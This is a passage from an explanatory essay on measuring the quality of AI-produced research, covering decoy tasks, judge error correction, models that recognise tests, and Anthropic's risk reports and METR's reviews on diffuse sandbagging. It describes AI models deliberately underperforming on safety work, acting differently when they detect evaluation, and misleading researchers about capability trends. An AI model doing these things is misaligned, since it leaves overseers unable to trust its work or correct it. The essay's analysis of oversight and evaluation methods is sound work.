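Every draft was poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same fifteen verdicts. The runs therefore provide some evidence of the reviewer's sensitivity but none of its specificity, since it never had a good paper to pass. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point. The evidence of sensitivity is also weaker than it would be with fifteen separate papers, because the drafts were successive versions of two papers.

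The details give some reason for doubt. The subagent mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the human graders rejected outright, and it listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited those recommendations in their final reports.

One could test whether the subagent can judge quality by mixing the agents' papers with good human papers on similar questions and having it review them all without knowing which is which. The subagent might object to the good papers too, like the model in Hamroun's test that recommended major revision or rejection every time.

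### Few cases and interested graders

Two projects is a very small sample. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to earn at least a weak accept, and the median answer was 30%. An agent with a 30% chance on each project would fail both 49% of the time, so the two rejections are unsurprising under that forecast. An agent with a 70% chance would still fail both 9% of the time, though it would be unlikely to score as low as 2 and 1.

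The method is therefore better at revealing large failures than at detecting slight underperformance spread across many tasks. With a known baseline, the laboratory in the earlier example needed about 155 scored plans to detect a fall of 0.3 points. At $3,000 each, 155 shadow evaluations would cost about $465,000 in model credit alone. The laboratory would also need 155 unpublished papers whose authors were willing to spend days reviewing.

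The graders had reasons to be harsh. The study's core team acknowledges in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and that they might prefer the approach they had taken themselves. The graders also co-authored the evaluation, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the graders' reviews.

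The AI reviewers had no approach to defend and listed many of the same flaws, which is modest evidence that the graders weren't simply protecting their work. Outside graders who didn't know the author would remove more of the doubt, but they would lack the months of experience with the question that make these graders worth asking, and their verdicts would have the usual noise of peer review.

### Answers that expire

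Once an answer is public, later models may train on it. SDPO became unusable as a test for the newest models before Epoch AI finished writing up its results. The personas paper is now also public. The first ten First Proof questions can't be used again, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

Keeping questions private lets assessors reuse them, but outsiders can't examine them, and someone has to hold the answers. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult problems, is mostly private, but OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. RealMath instead regularly collects new questions from recent papers.

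Even checking whether a question is suitable can leak it, because typing it into a commercial model sends it to the developer. For the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues opted out of having their queries used for training, but Google still kept the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they allowed only queries that the provider wouldn't store. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they couldn't try the problems on it before the test.

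Replacing expired questions makes scores hard to compare over time. If organisers discard problems that current models can solve, each new batch will be harder than the last, and the pass rate could stay the same while the systems improve. A laboratory could account for this by also giving each new batch to an older model. The older model's training data ends earlier, so the answers will be new to it too, and the difference between the two models' scores should depend less on the batch's difficulty than either score alone.

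Tests that rely on withheld answers are also limited to questions people have already answered. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, which gives a fairer picture of ordinary mathematics. This method needs no reference answers because a proof can be checked directly, so it doesn't work for experiment plans.

### What a human result represents

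A correct human result shows that work at least that good is possible, but it doesn't set an upper limit, as the new arguments in First Proof illustrate. Epoch AI's scale has no upper limit either, so a method with twice SDPO's improvement would score 200%.

A competent researcher would also not necessarily match SDPO's result, because people publish methods that worked, and Epoch AI picked one of these. If SDPO were the best of 20 equally skilled attempts, it would lie about 1.9 standard deviations above the average attempt. A score of 15% could then be better or worse than what a typical human team would achieve with 3,000 GPU-hours. The shadow evaluations have a similar imbalance, since the original papers took far longer than six days and used much more computing.

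A published result is one sample of good work, usually a favourable one. To get a human baseline, assessors would have to choose questions in advance, give human teams the same budget as the AI system, and count the teams that found nothing. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, compares agents with human experts under time limits, but a program can score its problems. For open-ended research, such a baseline would be expensive, and someone would still have to grade both the human and AI work.

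The human answer may also be wrong. If experts share a mistake, as they may on hard-to-supervise tasks, a system that avoided it would score worse than one that repeated it. This is less of a problem when the task is to predict experimental results, because the answer comes from the experiment rather than an expert's opinion.

Finally, a system may work differently when it knows that someone is testing it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be assessed against a NeurIPS review form. They thought hiding the assessment was increasingly impractical with capable models, and disclosing it let them explain exactly what they wanted. Their scores therefore describe the work of agents that knew they would be assessed. To learn about everyday work, a laboratory would have to hide questions with known answers among its ordinary tasks.

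## Decoy tasks mixed into real work

A decoy task is a task with a known answer that assessors mix, unmarked, into real work. A laboratory would collect decoys that resemble its AI system's ordinary tasks, add them to the queue at irregular times, and use the system's scores on them to interpret the rest of its work, for which the laboratory has no answers. Planted errors and withheld questions can both serve as decoys if the person or model under test can't tell them from the real work.

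Decoy tasks are hidden because people work differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* makes this point about forensic laboratories, where announced tests also tend to be easier than casework. In a 1977 American study, laboratories received some samples labelled as tests and others disguised as routine submissions. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that missed matches and false matches both seemed more common on the disguised samples.

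### Testing the worker and testing the judge

Decoys can test either the AI system that does the work or the judge that scores it. To test the system, the laboratory could ask it to design an experiment on a question that a colleague has just settled, then check whether the design would have led to the answer. To test the judge, the laboratory could add some plans known to be sound and others known to be seriously flawed to the judge's queue, then count how many of each kind the judge flags.

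The worker's results show how well the system does on tasks like the decoys. The judge's results are its sensitivity and specificity. These rates describe the judge, not the system, but the laboratory needs them to work out how many real plans are bad from the number the judge flags.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used decoys to test human judges in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. A quarter of the claims were decoys. Some were sentences with an error that the researchers had inserted, and others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the decoys correctly, even though they knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

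The specialists then reviewed cases where an AI checker disagreed with the recorded verdict, comparing the evidence for each side. After four rounds with progressively stronger checkers, accuracy on the decoys was 90.9%. Huang and colleagues thought it impractical to have several experts check each report, so without decoys they would have had little evidence that the first verdicts were poor.

An accuracy of 60.8% on decoys doesn't imply the same accuracy on real claims, because four in five of the decoys were false. A specialist who accepted every true claim and caught half of the false ones would score 60% on the decoys, but 95% on a report where one claim in ten is false. Assessors should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because these measures don't depend on the share of false claims in this way.

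### Crowd workers, airports and crime laboratories

Decoys are routine in crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people small sums to label images or text. *All That Glitters Is Gold*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, describes "gold questions", tasks whose answers the requester knows, as one of the most popular quality checks in the industry. The data-labelling company Appen tests contributors with such questions before and during a job, and automatically removes anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, engineers at Qure.ai describe hiding three recordings with known answers in every batch of 30. They had only three annotators, too few for statistics to reveal a mistake all three made.

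Gold questions can also improve the work. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* compared several standard quality methods on an image-labelling task and found that only visible gold questions, which gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy, helped. But once a worker knows a question was a test, it is no longer a decoy for that worker. Gold sets are also small, so workers can come to recognise the questions even if nobody announces them.

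Many airport X-ray machines insert decoys, which are pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs, into the images of passengers' bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a message then tells the security officer whether they caught or missed the decoy. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European rules, officers at many airports who miss too many decoys must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport studied in the 2022 paper, officers caught 88% of the decoys.

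The inserted threats also affect the performance they are used to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports use the images partly to make threats appear more often. The 88% therefore describes officers who regularly see fake threats, and they might do worse if the fakes stopped. Human reviewers of experiment plans might likewise read more carefully if they knew that some plans contained deliberate flaws.

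The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, tests its whole process with decoy cases. Its quality staff invent each case, with a fictitious suspect and a real street address, and submit the evidence through the police property room. They aim for decoys to equal about 5% of each section's monthly casework. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 decoy cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

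Testing the whole process exposed a weakness that a test of chemical analysis alone would have missed. In one drug case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the form requesting a fingerprint examination, and the analysis then made that examination impossible. The centre added another check. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, predicts that the programme will produce an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory actually practises it.

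### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Once decoys have supplied a judge's error rates, the laboratory can correct its count of bad plans, as it could after a planted-error test. The method comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, because the positives include false alarms and leave out missed cases. In terms of experiment plans:

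flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the same correction as before, written with specificity instead of the false-alarm rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 72 of the 400 real plans (18%), and its sensitivity on decoys was 0.6 and its specificity 0.9. The true rate of bad plans is then (0.18 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 16%, or 64 plans. The judge caught about 38 of those and wrongly flagged about 34 sound ones.

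The flagged rate is close to the corrected rate in this example only because the missed bad plans and the false alarms nearly cancel. If the judge's sensitivity on real plans is 0.3, the true rate is 0.08/0.2 = 40%, or 160 bad plans. The judge would still flag 72 plans, so the laboratory couldn't use its flags to tell the two cases apart.

The denominator measures how much better the judge is than chance. As it approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result. Suppose the laboratory measured the judge's rates on 60 flawed and 60 sound decoys. The 95% range around the estimate of 16% would then run from about 1% to 31%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most real plans are sound and the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Using 300 sound decoys instead of 60 would narrow the range to about 6% to 26%.

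The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge flagged only 8% of real plans, fewer than the 10% expected from false alarms alone, the formula would give −4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify whether points raised by different reviewers were similar. In calibration, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its classifications of 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumes the rates are constant across all of them.

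No correction works if the judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that issued the final verdict didn't use the judge's notes or quality scores, so it passed all 220. A laboratory that tested only its judge would miss this kind of fault, so it should send its decoys through the whole process and count the ones that somebody acts on.

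### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the laboratory gives its AI system 60 decoys that a program can grade, and the system passes them all. If the system fails a share p of such tasks, the probability of 60 passes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That probability is 5% when p is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the laboratory can only rule out failure rates above about 5%. A rate of 5% would mean 20 bad plans among the year's 400. For any reasonably large number of clean decoys n, a good approximation is:

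highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

The laboratory would need about 300 decoys without a failure to rule out failure rates above 1%. If it followed Houston's practice and added decoys equal to 5% of its work, it would use 20 a year, so the first 60 would take three years.

Houston's record shows how much the number of cases matters. The table applies the exact form of this bound to each discipline. It leaves out 40 firearms cases in which a second examiner repeated an analysis, because those examiners knew about the exercise.

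| Discipline | Completed decoys, all satisfactory | Recognised as tests | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 53% |

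Pooling the 861 cases would give a bound of about 0.3%, but almost half of them are blood tests, which are weak evidence of how well the centre compares bullets. A research laboratory would have the same problem if it pooled decoys about code with decoys about experimental design.

The bound is weaker when a fallible judge grades the decoys. If the judge detects only 60% of failures, 60 apparent passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, or up to about 16% if it detects only 30%. Zhang and colleagues applied the same bound to the automated check itself. It detected none of 23 defects, so it probably detects no more than 13% of such defects.

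A clean record is also poor evidence against diffuse underperformance, because a slightly uninformative plan still passes. The laboratory could instead score each decoy answer from 1 to 6 and compare the average with the known quality of good answers. But with the standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed earlier, an average of 60 scores has a margin of error of about 0.38 points, which is larger than the 0.3-point fall the laboratory wants to detect.

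### The resemblance condition

All these calculations assume that the decoys resemble real work in difficulty and appearance. If the decoys are easier, the measured rates will be too favourable. If they look different, the person or model being tested may treat them differently.

The decoy images used in airport screening often look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them, and the officers judged that 34% contained a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the machine had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. If officers caught every unrealistic threat, their overall hit rate of 88% would imply a rate of 82% for the realistic ones, so artificial-looking decoys can make performance look better than it is.

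Difficulty is harder to match, even when the decoys are real outputs. In Fiedler's comparison on biology questions, the AI judges graded Gemma 3's answers much less reliably than Qwen 2.5's. Because human labels are expensive, a lab might still measure a judge's error rates once and use them for both models. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy under each method, with 95% ranges in brackets.

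| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with one set of error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

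Correcting the scores with shared error rates roughly doubled their error. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but made the ranges too wide to be useful. These were multiple-choice questions with official answers, so a laboratory should expect at least as much trouble if it measures a judge's error rates on one model's experiment plans and applies them to the next model's plans.

It is especially hard to make decoys resemble real tasks in frontier research. One of the laboratory's real tasks might be to plan an honesty test for an unreleased model. A decoy has to come from finished research, so it will probably concern an older model, for which people already know which tests work. It will also tend to be easier, because researchers finish the questions they can answer and abandon many of the others. And it will be better defined, because assessors need a definite answer to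 score. Planning real research also requires judging whether the question is worth a month of computing time, and a decoy with a definite answer may not test that judgement at all.

The laboratory could disguise an old question by changing the models and datasets it mentions. But the changes might alter the answer, and somebody would have to run the experiment again to find out. Making decoys harder creates a similar problem, because the people who write them become less certain of the answers.

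### Errors in the answer key

Even simple decoys can have wrong answer keys. In Houston, every unexpected result came from a mistake in preparing the decoy. In one case, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. In another, staff submitted a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, but it held too little of it for the analysis to detect.

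A supervisor could settle the matter by reanalysing the cigarette, but no such test exists for a disputed experiment plan. Assessors are also more likely to recheck a key when the system disagrees with it. They will find errors in the key that made the system look worse and overlook ones that made it look better, such as a mistake the system shares with the people who wrote the key. It is fairer to recheck a random sample of decoys whatever the result. Huang and colleagues went further and showed the specialists all the decoys afterwards so that they could confirm or dispute them.

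Wrong answer keys also distort the correction for an imperfect judge. Suppose the laboratory takes its sound decoys from published studies, and one in ten has a serious, unnoticed flaw. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a true specificity of 0.9 would flag 15% of these decoys, so the laboratory would measure its specificity as 0.85. If the judge flagged 18% of real plans, the laboratory would then estimate that about 7% were bad, instead of the correct 16%. Many of the apparent false alarms on the decoys would have been correct, and counting them as errors would lead the laboratory to discount real flaws in its own plans.

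### Models that recognise tests

Analysts in Houston recognised decoys from details such as unusually neat handwriting on a form and fired bullets that looked "too clean". The centre gives a gift card to anyone who correctly reports a decoy and charges $1 for a wrong guess. From these reports, quality staff learn which results to treat with caution and how to make the next decoys more realistic. Analysts sometimes guess correctly without a good reason. One examiner identified a decoy because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

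AI models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For each of the three closed developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested scored highest. All three have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

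Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, which shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked but not how often it thinks about tests during ordinary work. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Most of the tests were public benchmarks, which may look less like real work than a decoy that a laboratory builds from its own queue of tasks.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions unprompted that it might be being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the records from the main behavioural tests.

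If a model recognises a test, assessors can no longer assume that its results apply to ordinary work, because it may have behaved differently. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that such recognition might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it would have been less confident without the evidence from real work, which was several weeks of public use with no major incident.

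A laboratory can use the same kind of measurement to improve its decoys. Before using a new set, it could mix the decoys with real tasks and ask several models to pick out the decoys. A score well above 0.5 would show that the decoys look different from real tasks. A score near 0.5 would suggest that they look similar, assuming the models answered honestly, but would not show that they are as difficult as real tasks.

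### Partial remedies

Newly finished research, like the unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used, makes better decoys than old research because its questions are current, but it still includes only projects that somebody managed to finish.

The laboratory can avoid the resemblance problem altogether by choosing real plans at random and checking them in depth. Since any plan could be chosen, the sample represents the system's actual work, and the system has nothing unusual to recognise. The laboratory can then combine these checks with the judge's verdicts on all the plans, using a method called PPI++ that Fiedler also tested:

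estimate = rate in checked sample + λ × (judge's rate for all plans − judge's rate for checked sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the in-depth checks. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead under both judges, but it estimated a lead of about 14 or 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

Checking a plan by carrying it out would take roughly 100 hours, based on Si and colleagues' projects, so 30 checks would occupy one person for about a year and a half. If the checkers found nine of the 30 plans to be bad, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, which just excludes the 16% that the decoys implied. Experts can also be wrong about the fuzzy parts of a plan even after 100 hours, so this remedy deals with unrepresentative decoys but not with systematic errors in human judgement.

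When the laboratory doesn't know how well its decoy results apply to real work, it can report the answer under each of several assumptions. The table shows these answers for the judge that flagged 18% of real plans.

| Sensitivity on real plans | True rate if specificity is 0.85 | True rate if specificity is 0.90 | True rate if specificity is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, as on decoys | 7% | 16% | 24% |
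| 0.45 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 40% | 52% |

A range from 7% to 52% is too wide to serve as a measurement of quality, but it may be enough for a decision. If the laboratory had decided in advance to stop using the system for experiment plans once at least 10% were bad, it would stop under eight of the nine assumptions. With a 30% limit, the decision would depend on how much worse the judge does on real plans than on decoys, and in-depth checks would be the best way to find out.

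## How developers and outside assessors judge AI research today

AI developers already have to decide how far to trust their systems with research. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. One danger they cover is "diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D" (research and development), in which a model very often does safety research slightly badly on purpose. The reports therefore show what evidence a leading developer has about the average quality of the research its models produce.

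### Diffuse sandbagging in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October of that year. The report covered the danger that the model might do certain things more often than its general ability would explain: write buggy or needlessly slow code, report fake data, spend too long on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas, and give false conclusions where people would trust its judgement. Each act would be simple, but to do catastrophic harm unnoticed, the model would have to act this way very often without doing dramatically worse than people would expect from its performance in other fields.

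That condition describes a comparison with a baseline, but Anthropic didn't make the comparison. Instead, it gave other reasons for thinking the danger was small and rated the strength of each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the situation in February with Claude Opus 4.6, kept most of these reasons, lowered the rating of one and added another.

| Reason for low concern | October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
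|---|---|---|
| The model probably has no motive to sandbag | Strong | Strong |
| People still take part in all critical research | Moderate | Weak |
| People or automated monitors would probably notice stated intentions | Weak | Weak |
| The model was only moderately good at sandbagging in a test | Weak | Not listed separately |
| Training on checkable tasks discourages sandbagging | Not listed | Weak |

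Anthropic also removed one weak reason from the public version of the 2025 report.

The only strong reason concerns the model's motives, not the quality of its work. It also wouldn't apply to an unintended shortfall, such as one caused by training that rewarded reports for looking finished.

The second reason weakened as Anthropic came to depend more on its models. In 2025, it thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard. By February 2026, it had raised that limit to four times as long. These are loose upper limits, and a 10% delay to every project would fall well within them. They also cover only time, so an experiment that finishes on schedule but measures the wrong thing would not count as a loss.

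In the 2025 test, Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research badly without a weaker model noticing. Its work was generally either sabotaged obviously enough to catch or good enough to count as adequate. Anthropic didn't rely on this result, because it is hard to be sure that a model is sandbagging as well as it can. The test measured how well Opus 4 could hide poor work when told to, not how good its ordinary work was.

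The February report comes closest to measuring research quality in its discussion of training. Anthropic argues that training a model on checkable coding and machine-learning tasks discourages it from sandbagging on them, and that this effect probably carries over somewhat to safety experiments. As support, Anthropic reports that scores on safety-related tests improved from model to model in much the same pattern as scores on other tests.

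Parallel improvement is evidence that a model has not suddenly started holding back on safety work, but it is only weak evidence against a steady shortfall. If three successive models could have scored 50, 60 and 70 on safety tests but each lost a tenth of its score, the results would be 45, 54 and 63, which still rise by the same proportions. The tests also can include only safety work that somebody knows how to score.

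Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not confident" that unusually poor performance in one research area would reveal sandbagging, because areas differ so much in difficulty and in the infrastructure they use. It had no baseline for distinguishing sandbagging from the effects of harder work, so it relied on what it called less direct considerations.

METR, an outside reviewer, had accepted the earlier version of this argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that diffuse sandbagging by Opus 4 added little risk and found no fault with the evidence on that point. But METR challenged a related claim, that heavy training for reliable performance would have made sandbagging on complex tasks difficult. Anthropic hadn't described that training, and if it consisted mostly of short tasks, it might have done little to prevent sandbagging on long ones.

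METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the value of earlier models as a baseline. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's limited reliability was probably genuine because it fitted a gradual trend across models, and that a model would have little strategic reason to pretend to be less able. METR replied that a misaligned model might benefit from misleading researchers about such trends.

### Asking the staff

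If nobody can measure the quality of an AI system's research, a developer can ask the people who work with it. In the February report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help judge a separate danger, that AI could automate research and greatly speed up progress. Its automated tests had become less useful for this. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set, and it scored 0.613 on another. Anthropic could have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the second score had been below 0.6, a threshold based on the test designer's judgement.

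Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none thought this more likely than not. They said the model had a lot of "raw power" but lacked taste, couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks, and didn't revise its plans well when it got new information. These comments are much more informative than the yes-or-no result. They are useful because they concern the less clearly defined part of research, which the automated tests largely leave out.

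In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) set out several objections to the survey:

- **Sample size.** Sixteen answers are few. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the technical staff, 16 identical answers would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing.
- **Coarse answers.** The lowest probability on offer was "<50%". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who each saw a 1% chance.
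- **Framing.** The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- **Selective follow-up.** Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but METR mentions no similar check on the other eleven.
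- **Calibration.** METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

The follow-up may have been reasonable, since Anthropic says the five respondents had misunderstood the threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But people can misread a question in either direction, and rechecking only the alarming answers corrects only the errors that made the model look more capable. One of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

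METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report.

The doubt about calibration came from trials in which METR randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, and developers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable (METR, 2026). In a later trial, the original developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR suspects that the true speedup was larger, because the experiment was missing many of the developers and tasks that would have shown it. Such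 trials need people who will still work without AI, so the baseline becomes harder to obtain as AI becomes more useful.

Staff estimates have since risen steeply. In February, the median respondent at Anthropic reported being twice as productive. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

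In a July 2026 note, METR explains part of the gap. Researchers may write code that adds nothing to the research, perhaps because writing it with AI is fun, and progress also depends on computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. Staff estimates of their own output, even if perfectly accurate, would not have measured the value of the research.

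### METR's doubts about the August report

By the time of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had said in both earlier reports that it expected growing reliance on AI to weaken its case against diffuse sandbagging. Diffuse sandbagging was still first on its list of risk pathways in April 2026, when Anthropic updated its assessment for Claude Mythos Preview.

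In October 2026, METR reviewed the August report's section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models' values. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

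Doubt about the methods makes a reassuring result less valuable. Suppose an assessment would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. An assessment that had never missed a high risk in realistic trials would be far more persuasive, but nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to use in such trials.

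METR's main reason for reassurance, limited ability, also applies less to diffuse sandbagging than to other dangers. It is a good reason to doubt that a model could secretly copy itself to an outside server, which would take many difficult steps. In its own reports, however, Anthropic rates the individual acts in diffuse sandbagging as low in complexity, since the model only has to underperform when an easy opportunity arises. That leaves the argument about motives, which was Anthropic's only strong reason in February. METR thought the August evidence could not confidently establish that argument.

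### A doubled pace on checkable tasks

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR had access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models during its 11-week investigation.

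Much of the evidence came from an index that combines benchmark scores into a single number. METR compared how quickly the index had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025/yearly gain before October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

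Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR about baselines. One is that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. If the normal yearly gain were a quarter larger than the one METR used, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. More years of data could help settle this.

The other caveat is that the index covers easily verified tasks, so it may overstate improvement. This is harder to settle because calculating an acceleration requires two rates of progress, and nobody has either for fuzzy research. Suppose a laboratory's experiment plans averaged 4.2 out of 6 last year and 4.3 this year, while its models' benchmark scores rose twice as fast as before. The plans may have improved as much as anyone should expect, if good judgement is harder to train, or they may have fallen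 well short of what the new model could do. The benchmark trend is not enough to tell which is true, for the same reason that Anthropic could not rely on comparing one area of research with another.

The finding still matters despite this caveat, because much research consists of well-specified tasks, and a developer that completes them faster can try more ideas. METR thought its figure might understate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research process. But a developer could double its pace on checkable work while the quality of its safety judgements stayed the same or fell.

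Expert expectations would also have been a poor baseline. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In another update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

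Outsiders can check little of METR's assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removals and said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

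The public version of the August report described the effect of AI on research speed as "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

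### Other developers

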